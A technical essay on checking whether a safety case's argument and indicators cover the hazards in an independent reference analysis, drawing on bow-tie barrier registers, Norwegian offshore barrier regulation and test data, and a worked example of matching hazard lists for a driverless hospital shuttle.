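Suppose the argument for the petrol tank claims that it will not overflow because staff measure the remaining space before each delivery. The register also lists the high-level trip, which no claim in the argument covers. The real tank therefore has more protection than the argument needs, but the argument contains no reason for the company to keep the trip. If a manager had the trip removed to save money, every indicator derived from the argument would stay within its threshold.

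Even if the argument mentions the trip, it may leave out a degradation control. It might support the claim "the trip is reliable" with the manufacturer's failure data and monitor how often the sensor breaks down. The register shows that the trip also depends on a second technician checking it after each test. If those checks stop, the trip could stay disabled for months while the sensor's record shows no failures. Johnson and colleagues list this kind of maintenance error among the ways an overfill trip can fail, along with missed inspections and failure to notice that a trip was necessary. A good register probably adds most to an argument built from component reliability by identifying degradation controls.

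The register may have a whole threat line with no counterpart in the argument. For example, staff at HSE's storage site could send a delivery to the wrong tank and overfill it. Measuring the space in the intended tank would not prevent this, though a trip on the wrong tank might. The reviewer should therefore check each barrier against the new threat before deciding the argument already covers it.

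The argument may also omit the right-hand side of the bow tie. If its main claim is that the tank will not overflow, it has no place for the firewater system or an evacuation, and every mitigating barrier will appear to be missing. These apparent gaps all come from one missing claim, that people can survive an overflow if prevention fails. If another document makes that claim, the reviewer should check that somebody monitors it.

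The condition column can also reveal a false claim rather than a missing one, for example if the argument includes a claim that the trip works but the register shows it as impaired. The operator needs to know this immediately, without waiting for the review to finish.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

Indicators need thresholds, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to derive them from a safety target. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors and a controller to keep it near the centreline. The bow tie covers taxiing at 25 knots at dusk on a wet runway, in poor visibility and with no crosswind.

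The bow-tie shows two of the many possible threats: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft off course, and centreline markings that are hidden or hard to see. Either can cause the top event, in which the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The consequence is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Four barriers are meant to prevent the top event: runtime monitoring, a fallback for the controller, redundancy, and a fallback for the neural network. After the top event, the remaining barrier is emergency braking.

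The target is no more than one overrun in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of all operations take place in the conditions covered by the bow tie, a million operations include 100,000 of that kind. Denney and Pai therefore set the indicator for these conditions at no more than one overrun in 100,000 operations.

This calculation uses up the whole allowance, because one overrun in those 100,000 operations leaves none for the other 900,000. To give these conditions half the allowance, the operator would have to set the limit at one overrun in 200,000. A reviewer should add up the limits for all conditions, because each one can look reasonable even when the total is too high.

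Nobody can wait for 100,000 operations to find out whether a barrier works, so the barriers have indicators too. In the example, the fallback for the neural network succeeded in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Its indicator allows two failures in ten operations. Suppose the airport then wants to use the runway more efficiently, and the operator lets the aircraft drift further before the fallback takes over. It fails in four of the next ten operations. Combining these with the tests gives

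(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71%.

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the markings are hard to see, which increases the estimated chance of an overrun by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance reaches about 24 in 100,000. An indicator that counted only overruns could still read zero, because the chance can rise this much before any aircraft leaves the runway.

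The example is meant as an illustration, and two details need correcting before anyone copies it. The initial estimate of 1.6 overruns in 100,000 exceeds the limit of one in 100,000. Denney and Pai also infer that the markings were hidden in only four of the ten operations, but count the other six as successes for the fallback. If the aircraft did not need the fallback in those six, the fallback failed every time it was needed. A register should record how often a barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

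### Consistency between indicators and argument

Denney and Pai want the indicators and the argument to stay consistent as engineers change them. They follow the bow tie from right to left to argue that the risk of each consequence is acceptable because the events that could cause it are under control, the barriers work, and the initial threats are as rare as the analysts assumed. Each indicator monitors one of these claims about a barrier or an event.

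They define consistency with two operations. *F* takes an argument and extracts its indicators. *G* takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument around them. Two conditions must hold:

- Applying *G* and then *F* returns the original indicators, so nothing measurable gets lost on the way through the argument.
- Applying *F* and then *G* to an argument returns a skeleton that fits inside it. The real argument may contain more reasoning, but it must include the reasons for having each indicator.

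This is stricter than the coverage score discussed earlier, because it also requires a reason for each indicator. An engineer could use it to find indicators that nobody has justified, or numerical claims that nobody monitors. It does not yet cover changes such as replacing a barrier.

But the two conditions would still hold if the analysts had never thought of hidden centreline markings, because the threat would be missing from both the indicators and the argument.

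The bow tie cannot serve as an independent reference here either. Denney and Pai treat it as part of the safety case, and the argument is supposed to follow its structure, so comparing the two would reveal only copying mistakes. To find a missing threat, the reviewer would need a bow tie made independently, such as one for runway overruns that the airport's staff had drawn from incident reports without seeing the aircraft's safety case.

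### The criticism that bow ties assume a chain of events

A bow tie may miss the same ways an accident can happen as the safety case's argument does, even if it was drawn independently. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson restates the objection behind STAMP, that many accidents are not chains of failures, and applies it to traditional tools such as bow ties, which use barriers to try to break the chain.

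Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system shut the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective devices had worked as designed.

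A bow-tie register could easily miss a conflict between two barriers. Suppose the plant had one bow tie for liquid entering the flare and another for excess pressure in the reactor. Shutting the discharge line would be a barrier in the first, and keeping it open would be one in the second. Both could pass their tests and be marked green. The independence rule might not help either, because it compares barriers on the same line of a diagram, and these two are in different diagrams.

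CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that using a bow tie does not commit a team to any particular theory of accidents. The diagram puts barriers in a sequence, but the weaknesses in them can develop in complicated ways. A team can also build a bow tie from a non-linear analysis, such as one using Leveson's own accident model. In their view, a bow tie is meant to identify what has to go right and how to make sure it does. Boult and colleagues list the charge that bow ties oversimplify accidents among the "unfair" criticisms that prompted the book.

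This is a good defence of using bow ties to manage known barriers. Maintenance staff need a clear list of what to keep working, and a diagram of every possible interaction would be little use to them. The defence is less convincing for using bow ties to discover causes, and CCPS does not really claim that they do this. CCPS states in its book that bow-tie analysis does not identify hazards, and that a team must first find them by other means. One such method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers deviations from the intended design, such as too much flow. CCPS also warns that important scenarios can be lost when somebody transfers them to the bow tie.

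A barrier register is therefore a strong reference for controls but a weak one for causes. If it lists a trip that the argument omits, the reviewer can inspect the trip. If it reveals no missing threats, that is only weak evidence that none are missing, especially when the register and the argument are based on the same HAZOP. The reviewer should obtain that study and check whether any of its scenarios are missing from the bow ties. For equipment that shares valves, software or operators, an STPA of the shared parts is a better way to find conflicts like the one at Moerdijk.

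The register's history is also worth checking. Johnson and colleagues recommend that reviewers start each regular bow-tie review by asking whether there are new threats or other changes in the demands on the barriers. If a plant has changed its products and software over ten years and nobody has added a threat line, the reviewers have probably checked only the condition of the existing barriers.

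## Using Norwegian offshore barrier management as the reference

Norwegian oil and gas operators must establish, for each barrier, who does what with which equipment, how well the people and equipment have to perform, and whether they still perform that well. A barrier register shows only which barriers a plant has and what condition they are in. Safety arguments often cover the equipment but leave out the people, so a reviewer can also use the Norwegian approach for systems outside oil and gas.

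### What the regulations require

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, regulates offshore safety in Norway. Its main rule on barriers is Section 5 of *The management regulations* (2010), last amended in December 2024. Section 5 requires operators to have barriers that can detect conditions leading to failures and accidents, make those events less likely to happen or develop, and limit the harm if they do.

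If one barrier is not enough, the operator needs several that are sufficiently independent. In its guideline to Section 5, Havtil explains that a single fault or incident should not be able to disable several important barriers at once. This requirement is broader than the bow-tie rule on independence, which applies only to barriers on the same line of a diagram.

Much of Section 5 covers what staff must know: which barriers exist, what each one is for, what performance the operator requires of the equipment, people and actions that make it work, and which barriers are impaired or out of action. The operator must repair those barriers or compensate for them in the meantime.

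Section 11 of the regulations also requires operators to state the assumptions behind a decision so that somebody can follow them up. Section 17 requires them to carry out risk analyses that identify possible accidents, the barriers against them and the performance those barriers need. An operator that complies should therefore already have most of the material for a reference analysis.

The rules are short, and Havtil's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) explains them at length. It is the third version of the regulator's "barrier memorandum", following versions in 2011 and 2013. The memorandum is not part of the regulations and adds no new requirements. Havtil audits companies only against the regulations, so a reviewer can use the memorandum to interpret Section 5, but an operator that departs from it has not necessarily broken a rule.

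### From accident scenario to status display

In the memorandum, the work starts with the accident scenarios that could arise in each area of the facility. For each scenario, the operator decides what the barriers have to do, such as prevent ignition. This task is the barrier function. The things that carry it out are barrier elements, which Havtil sorts into three kinds:

- Technical elements are equipment and systems.
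- Organisational elements are people with a defined role and specific competence.
- Operational elements are the actions those people must perform.

"Organisational" is confusing here because it refers to the control room operator on duty, not the company's management. The memorandum's own summary is easier to remember: "Who does what with which equipment" when something goes wrong.

Each element then gets verifiable performance requirements, which Havtil groups under functionality, integrity and robustness. Functionality is the effect an element has on the accident, and integrity is its ability to be in place and intact at all times. Robustness is its ability to survive the accident and to cope with conditions somewhat different from those the designers expected. For a control room operator, the requirements could be specific competence, a short response time and a deputy who can take over.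 The company must also assess what the person can do after training, so attending a course is not always enough.

The table applies this to a gas leak that could cause an explosion. Most of the equipment and the control room operator's task come from examples in the memorandum. The welder's task, the figures and the tests are illustrative.

| Function | Equipment | Person and action | Required performance | Verification |
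|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the leak | Gas detectors and the logic that reads them | None | Raise the alarm within 10 seconds of gas reaching the set concentration | Expose each detector to test gas |
| Prevent ignition | Logic and circuit breakers | Welder puts out the torch | Power off within 5 seconds, torch out within 15 | Trip the breakers in a test, hold unannounced drills |
| Isolate the leaking section | Shutdown valves | None | Close within 30 seconds and stay tight | Closure test and leak test |
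| Relieve the pressure | Push button, blowdown valves and flare | Control room operator recognises the leak and presses the button | Button pressed within two minutes, valves fully open 15 seconds later | Simulator drills, opening tests |

The automatic system can cut the electricity but cannot put out a welder's torch. In this design it does not start the pressure relief either, so gas keeps escaping from the isolated section until the operator presses the button, however reliable the blowdown valves are. The operator may be slow because of fatigue, a heavy workload or a badly designed alarm screen. Havtil calls these performance-influencing factors and advises companies to track the significant ones.

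Verification happens at different intervals. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) describes a status panel that staff consult every day when they plan and approve work. If the panel shows that gas detectors in one area are out of service, for instance, a supervisor can refuse to allow welding there. Other tools detect gradual deterioration, and some checks of the whole system happen only every few years.

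Somebody also has to decide when an indicator on the panel changes colour. *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, 2025) gives a simplified rule for a control system's daily backups, which should be 90% reliable. Staff check ten backups from the last two weeks. Zero or one failure is green, two to four are yellow, and five or more are red.

Ten checks are too few to support much confidence. If the backups really worked only 80% of the time, the chance of at most one failure in ten would be

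0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 38%.

The panel would therefore be green more than a third of the time even if the barrier fell well short of its requirement. It would be yellow or red about 26% of the time if the backups were exactly 90% reliable. A reviewer who relies on a status display should find out how many tests each colour is based on.

### Gaps in a claim that a barrier exists

Suppose a platform's safety argument claims that it has gas detection and pressure relief, and supports the claim with drawings and certificates. The claim is true, and an indicator that counts installed detectors will stay within its threshold. Comparing it with the table above would expose several gaps:

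- No claim covers the control room operator, who has to start the pressure relief.
- No claim states how quickly the detectors, valves or people must act.
- The argument does not rule out a single fault, such as a failed power supply, that disables both the detectors and the relief valves.
- It does not identify conditions in which a barrier will not work. Havtil's example is weather too rough to launch a rescue boat.
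- It contains nothing about what the crew must do while a barrier is out of service.

The gap can be larger in drilling, where an unexpected flow of gas or liquid into the well, called a kick, can become a blowout. The best-known protection is the blowout preventer, a set of large valves on top of the well. In 2025, mobile drilling rigs reported only five failures in 14,088 function tests of their drilling blowout preventers, which could support a strong argument for the equipment.

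But people have to notice the kick and respond to it before the blowout preventer is any use, and the preventer's test record doesn't cover how they do this. In the memorandum's example, a specialist called a mudlogger watches the volume of drilling fluid and warns the driller, who decides what to do. Havtil suggests requirements for the level at which they must act, how quickly they respond and how they confirm messages to each other. It also lists language, cooperation and workload among the factors that affect them.

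Havtil warns that several minor departures from requirements may be critical in combination, and Hauge and Øien point out that major accidents typically involve the failure of more than one barrier. A reviewer should therefore assess all the barriers against a given accident together, because an argument may make a satisfactory claim for each barrier and still not cover the case where two are impaired at once.

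### Test results from the Norwegian shelf

Norwegian operators report their barrier tests to the regulator, Havtil, for its yearly survey of risk levels (RNNP). The newest edition, *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), covers 2025. It includes about 95,000 tests on production facilities of the ten main kinds of equipment that protect against oil and gas accidents, and 644 of those tests failed.

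| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Overall share that failed | Average of the facilities' shares | Industry norm | Facilities above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Shutdown valves on risers (pipes up from the seabed) | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Wing and master valves on wellheads | 18,101 | 130 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2% | 7 of 84 |
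| Safety valves down in the well | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Pressure safety valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Blowout preventers | 2,915 | 16 | 0.5% | 0.6% | None | Not applicable |
| Deluge valves for firefighting water | 1,940 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Fire pumps (start test) | 5,069 | 21 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 of 61 |

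Most of this equipment works when staff test it. Blowdown and deluge valves miss the norm on both measures. For riser valves and the valves down in the well, the verdict depends on how one takes the average. If facility *j* had *xⱼ* failures in *yⱼ* tests, and there are *n* facilities, the two measures are

overall share = Σ*xⱼ* ÷ Σ*yⱼ*

average share = (1/*n*) × Σ(*xⱼ* ÷ *yⱼ*).

Facilities that run many tests dominate the overall share. In the average share, a facility with two tests counts as much as one with 200. If the first had one failure and the second had none, the overall share would be 0.5% and the average 25%. Havtil recommends looking at both, especially for equipment with few tests.

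The number of facilities above the norm also needs careful interpretation, because a single failure puts any facility with fewer than 100 tests above a norm of 1%. Facilities that tested riser valves for leaks averaged only about seven tests each, so one failed test put a facility far above the norm. A reviewer checking one platform should look at its results over several years. Over that longer period, 43 of the facilities miss the norm for blowdown valves, which is harder to explain by chance. The norm was stricter until 2016, at 0.5%.

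The interval between tests also affects the share of tests that fail. Suppose a valve develops a fault about once in 100 years. If staff test it every year, about 1% of tests will fail. If they test it every six months, about 0.5% will, because there is less time for a fault to develop between tests. Testing more often is an improvement, because staff find faults sooner, but the lower failure rate it produces does not mean that one operator has better valves than another. Havtil has seen that test intervals differ but has not worked out the effect. Operators also use somewhat different definitions of failure for pressure safety valves.

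A test can also miss faults. The failure rate for watertight doors on mobile facilities rose steeply in 2025, and Havtil attributes the rise to some facilities adopting a new, more accurate method of checking them. The doors had probably not deteriorated that suddenly, so any indicator based on the older test would have overstated their reliability.

Almost all the barrier data concern equipment. The exception is muster drills, in which everyone on board must report to an assigned place within a time limit. Crews missed the limit in 102 of 1,371 timed drills, a failure rate of 7.4%. Companies set their own limits, from 3 to 25 minutes, so this rate is hard to compare with a valve's. Still, it suggests that a safety case with detailed claims about detectors and none about people may omit one of the less reliable parts of the system. Havtil adds that people are unlikely to muster faster in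 a real accident than in a drill.

Late work does not appear in the failure shares, because a test that nobody carried out cannot fail. In its English summary, Havtil (2026) reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in 2025. The part critical to health, safety or the environment fell somewhat, but several facilities were still behind schedule on such work. A safety argument that cites a low failure rate should therefore also include a claim that the tests happen on time.

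### Hazards with no tests

These data can show that an argument omits a control the rest of the industry tests every year, such as blowdown valves, or assumes a reliability that the facility's own results contradict. But somebody has to recognise a hazard and choose a barrier before anyone can test it, so even perfect results are no evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

In 2015 a wave broke windows in the living quarters of the mobile facility COSLInnovator, killing one person and injuring four. The survey's regular tests cover watertight doors and ballast valves, but not whether windows can withstand a wave. The survey counted the accident afterwards under its broad category for structural damage.

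The survey's indicators do not cover some accidents. One person died in February 2024 when a rescue helicopter crashed during a training exercise. Havtil describes the accident in its summary but leaves it out of the helicopter indicators, because they do not cover training flights, which have a different kind of risk from ordinary flights. This exclusion is reasonable for measuring trends in passenger transport, but a reviewer who used only the indicators as the reference would miss the risk of fatal accidents on training flights.

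The barrier documents and the safety argument may also rest on the same risk analysis, so neither would cover a hazard missing from it. The memorandum states that nobody can be sure of having identified every possible incident, and it calls for barriers with some margin for the unexpected. That margin may help in an accident, but it does not help a reviewer identify the missing hazards.

### Problems in practice

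The general requirement for barriers dates from 2002, and Havtil acknowledges that companies have taken time to implement it. In its audits, Havtil found that companies had concentrated on equipment and had identified the human part of barriers only to a limited extent. This was the main reason for the 2017 memorandum. Hauge and Øien had reported the same emphasis a year earlier. Britain seems to have a similar problem. *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, a paper on regulating human factors in the North Sea, finds that the tasks people must perform appear to be the least firmly established part of the model.

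A Norwegian barrier register may therefore have the same gap as the argument. If the entry for pressure relief lists the button, valves and flare but no operator, the reviewer should return to the scenario and ask the control room staff what they would do. Older facilities may need more work, because some were designed without a systematic basis for barrier management.

Companies also disagree about what counts as a barrier element. According to the memorandum, a procedure can describe how to make a barrier work but is not an element. However, *Annex K* (Hostrup, 2026), a set of slides on new Norwegian guidance for structures and marine systems, includes procedures, maintenance and training requirements among the operational and organisational elements. Hostrup works for Equinor, one of Norway's main operators, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the difference.

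The disagreement affects the comparison. Under Hostrup's reading, an argument that mentions an emergency procedure might seem to cover the human part of a barrier. Under Havtil's, the reviewer would still need to know who carries out the procedure, how quickly, and how anyone has checked this. I think Havtil's reading is better for finding gaps, because a procedure can be up to date even if nobody on the night shift has practised it.

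The verification data are also inconsistent and incomplete in places. Before 2014, some companies reported blowout preventer tests as one total per unit and others reported each component separately, so Havtil advises caution with the figures for those years. It has also found cases where companies assessed and dealt with deterioration in pipelines, risers or subsea equipment without reporting it. Audits of some operators suggest that more repair work on surfaces, insulation and passive fire protection (such as fire-resistant coatings) is outstanding than the maintenance data show. A reviewer who finds a reassuring number in the reference should check at least a few of the records behind it.

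### What does not count as a barrier

Havtil reserves the word "barrier" for measures that have a specific role once something has started to go wrong. Section 4 of the regulations covers the measures that keep normal operation safe, which the memorandum calls "safe and robust solutions". Good pipework, for example, makes a gas leak less likely, whereas a gas detector is a barrier because it is useful only if there is a leak. Performance-influencing factors, such as lighting or fatigue, affect how well a barrier works but are not part of it.

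Drawing the line here is practical, because a company that puts safety culture, training and every procedure in its barrier register will struggle to write a testable requirement for each one. Havtil found a widespread belief that anything that might help prevent an accident is a barrier.

A cross-check against barriers alone leaves out most of what prevents hazardous situations from arising. Suppose engineers raise the normal operating pressure, and small leaks become twice as common. Every detector and valve may still pass its tests. If the argument has no claim about operating pressure, comparing it with the barrier list will not reveal the omission. A reviewer can add the Section 4 measures and the main performance-influencing factors as a separate list, or use STPA to look for missing controls in normal operation.

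### Cyberattacks on control systems

Øien and colleagues' work on cyberattacks shows how much a barrier list can exclude. They sorted the requirements in two parts of IEC 62443, an international standard for the security of industrial control systems, into normal operation, barriers and performance-influencing factors. A requirement could belong to more than one group.

Three requirements about malicious software show the difference. Checking that a component is clean before installing it belongs to normal operation. Software that detects malicious code and stops it from running is a barrier. Testing that software and keeping it up to date are performance-influencing factors.

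Øien and colleagues classified 34 of the 87 requirements for the facility owner's security programme as related to barriers, along with 28 of the 51 requirements for the control system. A reference that included only these would leave out 61% of the programme requirements and 45% of the control system requirements. It would omit authentication, which establishes that users are who they say they are, because authentication is part of normal operation. A safety argument could then omit stolen passwords and still match the barrier list.

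Their method avoids this by having the company meet all the security requirements it has chosen, whether or not they concern barriers. The classification then determines only which measures must meet the stricter performance requirements of Section 5. Other industries could sensibly do the same. The reviewer would compare the argument with the full list but look for measured performance mainly among the barriers.

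Using the standard as the reference does not guarantee a complete list of barriers. Øien and colleagues assume that the standard covers all relevant barriers, and advise companies to add any they find missing. They also consider starting from attack scenarios, but recognise that someone would then have to show that the scenarios were complete. A cross-check would benefit from using both approaches, with different people working on each, because a scenario may require a measure that the standard lacks.

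### Structures and ballast systems

Barriers are hardest to separate from normal operation in a floating platform's structure and marine systems. The structure holds the platform up every day and also has to withstand a collision or explosion. Crews routinely use the ballast system to keep the platform level, and they use the same pumps and valves to save it if it starts to flood.

Hostrup's slides cover structures and marine systems, and describe Annex K to NORSOK N-005, a Norwegian petroleum standard. Hostrup argues that these systems account for a significant share of major accident potential but have had less attention than gas leaks and fires. The RNNP survey gives some support for this. It weights near misses by how many people they could have killed, and in 2025 structural damage contributed about 39% of the total, vessels serving the field that were on a collision course 29%, and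 leaks from processing equipment only about 6%. These shares vary a lot from year to year, and the low figure for leaks may partly reflect the attention they have had. Even so, nearly all the equipment in the survey's main barrier table is there to deal with oil, gas or fire.

Marine systems also depend heavily on people. Hostrup explains that they have no automatic response to an incident, so the crew has to understand the control system and coordinate the ballast pumps and valves by hand. The slides call for barriers that still work after any single technical failure or operator mistake. An argument that covers only backup pumps would address technical failure but not operator mistakes.

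A structure is harder to monitor because engineers can't stage a ship collision to test a platform. They rely mainly on calculations, supported by inspections for cracks and corrosion. An indicator for the structure would have to show whether those calculations still apply, for example after supply vessels become larger than the designers assumed.

For loss of stability, Hostrup's list of possible causes is as useful to a reviewer as the list of barriers. It includes errors in the computer that calculates how the platform is loaded and weight in the wrong place. Mobile facilities carried out about 17,000 tests of ballast valves in 2025, and well under 1% failed. But even if every valve worked, a crew could endanger a platform by moving water based on a wrong calculation of the platform's weight.

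## Matching the two lists and deciding what each gap means

Once the reference analysis is finished, reviewers have to compare it with the safety case entry by entry. Two teams that worked separately will describe the same danger in different words and at different levels of detail, so a search for identical text will find few matches. The reviewers have to judge whether two entries concern the same danger, and the number of gaps they find depends on those judgements.

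In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared 21 hazards from an FMEA with 22 from an STPA of the same system, which warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The author who had done the STPA found 12 matches. The author who had done the FMEA then reviewed them and found a thirteenth, so even someone who knew the system and one of the analyses well had overlooked a match.

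A false match does more harm than a missed one, because it hides a real gap and nobody has a reason to check the match again. A missed match creates a false gap, which somebody will probably notice when they try to fix it.

### The procedure

1. Freeze dated copies of the reference and of the safety case with its indicators, and number every entry.
2. Agree on the losses, equipment, places and activities in scope before anyone sees which entries match.
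3. Bring both lists to one level of detail by merging duplicates and splitting entries that combine several things.
4. Match the entries by meaning, not by wording.
5. Have two people do the matching separately, then settle their differences with a third.
6. Record a reason for every entry that has no match.

The first step can take a long time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to extract the argument from this material, and the effort can lead them to check little more than its presentation. A numbered list of claims and assumptions makes the later steps much easier.

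Freezing the lists also stops the people who wrote the argument from closing a gap by rewording a claim during the comparison. They can still improve the claim, but the new wording goes on a separate, dated list.

The reason for a non-match can be short, but it should be specific enough for someone else to dispute. "Not applicable" is too vague, but anyone can check a reason like "the vehicle has no reverse gear".

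### One level of detail

The word "hazard" can cause both false matches and false gaps. Gleirscher and Carlan use it for a component's failure mode in FMEA, a combination of failures in fault tree analysis, and an unsafe control action or its cause in STPA. In Denney and Pai's bow tie it is the top event, and in the petrol tank example it was the petrol itself. For an electric vehicle, all of these could appear under the heading "hazards":

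- lithium battery
- battery on fire
- charger keeps charging a full battery
- temperature cut-off does not work.

Before matching entries, the reviewers should label each one as a source of harm, a dangerous state, a cause or a control, whatever its original heading, so that they compare entries of the same kind. In the ocean-crossing example, this would have prevented the eleven apparent gaps, which arose because the two lists of "hazards" described different things.

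Reviewers then deal with duplicate entries. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes a study that applied a form of HAZOP to several kinds of diagram of a robot working around patients. One hazard appeared 11 times in the first kind of diagram, 13 times in the second and 32 times in the third. If reviewers counted all 56 entries, that one hazard would dominate any coverage score.

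Merging all entries that lead to the same hazard would discard useful detail. In the STPA by Sulaman and colleagues, the collision system can misjudge the risk because a sensor signal is missing, wrong or late. These causes share a hazard, but an operator may need a different check for each one. Two entries count as duplicates only if the same control would deal with both and the same indicator would reveal both.

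### Deciding whether two entries match

A good test is to imagine that the scenario in the reference has happened. If the argument covers it, a particular claim should now be false, and the evidence for that claim should relate to the scenario.

The second half of the test deals with very broad claims. "The vehicle avoids collisions" is false after any collision, so it could match dozens of entries. Suppose one entry describes the vehicle rolling backwards down a slope into a cyclist, but all the tests supporting the claim involve driving forwards. The evidence doesn't cover rolling backwards, so the claim doesn't match that entry. Reviewers should expect claims this broad, because Gleirscher and Carlan found that safety arguments tend to stay too abstract and cite large packages of material as evidence.

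A narrow claim can properly cover several scenarios. For example, "The vehicle cannot move while a door is open" may cover a child leaning out, a passenger still boarding and a door that opens during the journey. The reviewers still need to check each scenario. If the software checks the door only before departure, the claim has no support for a door that opens during the journey.

Such claims also make the hazards harder to count. Sulaman and colleagues report 30 distinct hazards, which is the total from both lists (21 + 22) minus 13 matches. That subtraction is exact only if each match pairs one hazard with one other, but two of their STPA hazards were more abstract and each corresponded to two FMEA hazards. Reviewers can avoid the problem by splitting the broader entry or by counting the matched entries on each list separately.

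Two people who match the lists separately will disagree about some entries. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of their agreement:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of entries on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement between reviewers is best measured before they discuss their judgements. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced STPA users reviewed a language model's answers independently but calculated kappa only after discussion, when they may already have resolved many of their differences. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, calculated kappa from its two experts' initial judgements and reported at least 0.97 on every field they judged.

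They judged the source of the risk, the next action and any safety constraints separately, which probably helped, although a benchmark answer is also easier to judge than a safety case. People comparing hazards could likewise judge the dangerous state, the circumstances and the control separately. If they agree that the state matches but the circumstances do not, the match is partial.

### Types of gap

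Each entry ends up with one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and monitored | Both lists include it, and the claim has an indicator | Would the indicator react if this scenario happened? |
| Matched but unmonitored | Both lists include it, but the claim has no indicator | Can anyone measure it, and is it worth measuring? |
| In the reference only | The argument has a missing claim | Does the real system have a control? |
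| In the argument only | The reference analysis missed it | Why, and what else is missing for the same reason? |

An entry that is matched and monitored may still need work. For example, one indicator counted pilots' training courses instead of checking whether the pilots obeyed collision warnings.

An entry that appears only in the argument may be missing from the reference because of how the team modelled the system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that control structures vary with the analysts' perspectives and significantly affect the results. The technique can also cause the gap, since a barrier register excludes most of normal operation. In either case the claim should stay in the argument, because its absence from the reference does not make it unnecessary.

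In a partial match, the argument covers some of an entry but not all of it. A common example is a claim that a control works, with no mention of a condition that disables it, such as the petrol tank's high-level trip being left off after a test. An argument might also cover a scenario in daylight but not at night, or a valve but not the person who has to open it.

When an entry matches only in part, reviewers should split it into the part that matches and the part that does not. If they mark the whole entry as a match, the results will not show the gap. Scoring it as half a match is little better, because the score does not show which part is missing.

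### An invented example: a driverless shuttle

This example is invented. A shuttle carries up to 12 people around a hospital site at up to 25 km/h, with no driver on board. A remote operator watches several shuttles and can stop one, or release it after it has stopped for an obstacle. The manufacturer based the safety argument on a fault tree and an FMEA. A separate team produced the reference by carrying out an STPA with help from hospital staff.

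The argument has 40 claims and assumptions, and 34 of them have indicators, so its coverage is 85% by its own count.

The reference has 54 raw entries. Three are duplicates, such as a door closing on a passenger, which the team listed once under the door controller and again under the remote operator. Three more are out of scope: a fire in the empty depot, which has its own safety case; theft from passengers, which is not one of the agreed losses; and the towing of a broken-down shuttle on a public road, which is a recovery contractor's responsibility. That leaves 48 entries.

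Working separately, one reviewer finds a match for 32 of the 48 and the other for 30. They agree on 42 entries, or 87.5%. By chance they would agree on

(32/48 × 30/48) + (16/48 × 18/48) = 54%,

so kappa is about 0.73. They take the other six entries to a third person, who accepts two as matches, for a final total of 30. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of the 30 matches a different item in the argument, and the reviewers have already split any partial matches.

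| | With an indicator | Without an indicator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| In the reference only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| In the argument only | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Combined list | 34 | 24 | 58 |

Two new coverage figures follow from the table:

coverage against the reference = 26 ÷ 48 = 54%

coverage against the combined list = 34 ÷ 58 = 59%.

The second figure is higher because it credits the manufacturer for eight monitored items that the reference analysis missed. Both are well below 85%, mostly because the 18 missing claims are now in the denominator. Neither figure includes hazards missing from both lists, which need a separate estimate. Both figures also weight every entry equally, so a missing claim about a minor injury lowers them as much as one about a death.

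### What to do about each gap

The list of gaps is more useful than the percentages, because each gap requires a decision. Five gaps from the shuttle example each lead to a different decision.

**This kind of gap needs a new claim, its evidence and then an indicator.** The argument includes a claim that the remote operator can check the road before releasing a stopped shuttle. The indicator for this claim is the share of time the connection is working. In the reference, a busy network delays the video by several seconds. The operator sees an empty crossing and releases the shuttle just as a child steps out. The connection has worked throughout, so the indicator stays within its threshold.

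This is a partial match, since the argument covers the control but not the delay that defeats it. The reviewers find that the operator's software disables the release button if the picture is more than half a second old, but nobody had included this safeguard in the argument. The manufacturer adds a claim that no operator can release a shuttle using an older picture, and supports it with tests on an overloaded network. It also adds an indicator that counts releases with an older picture, and investigates if there is even one.

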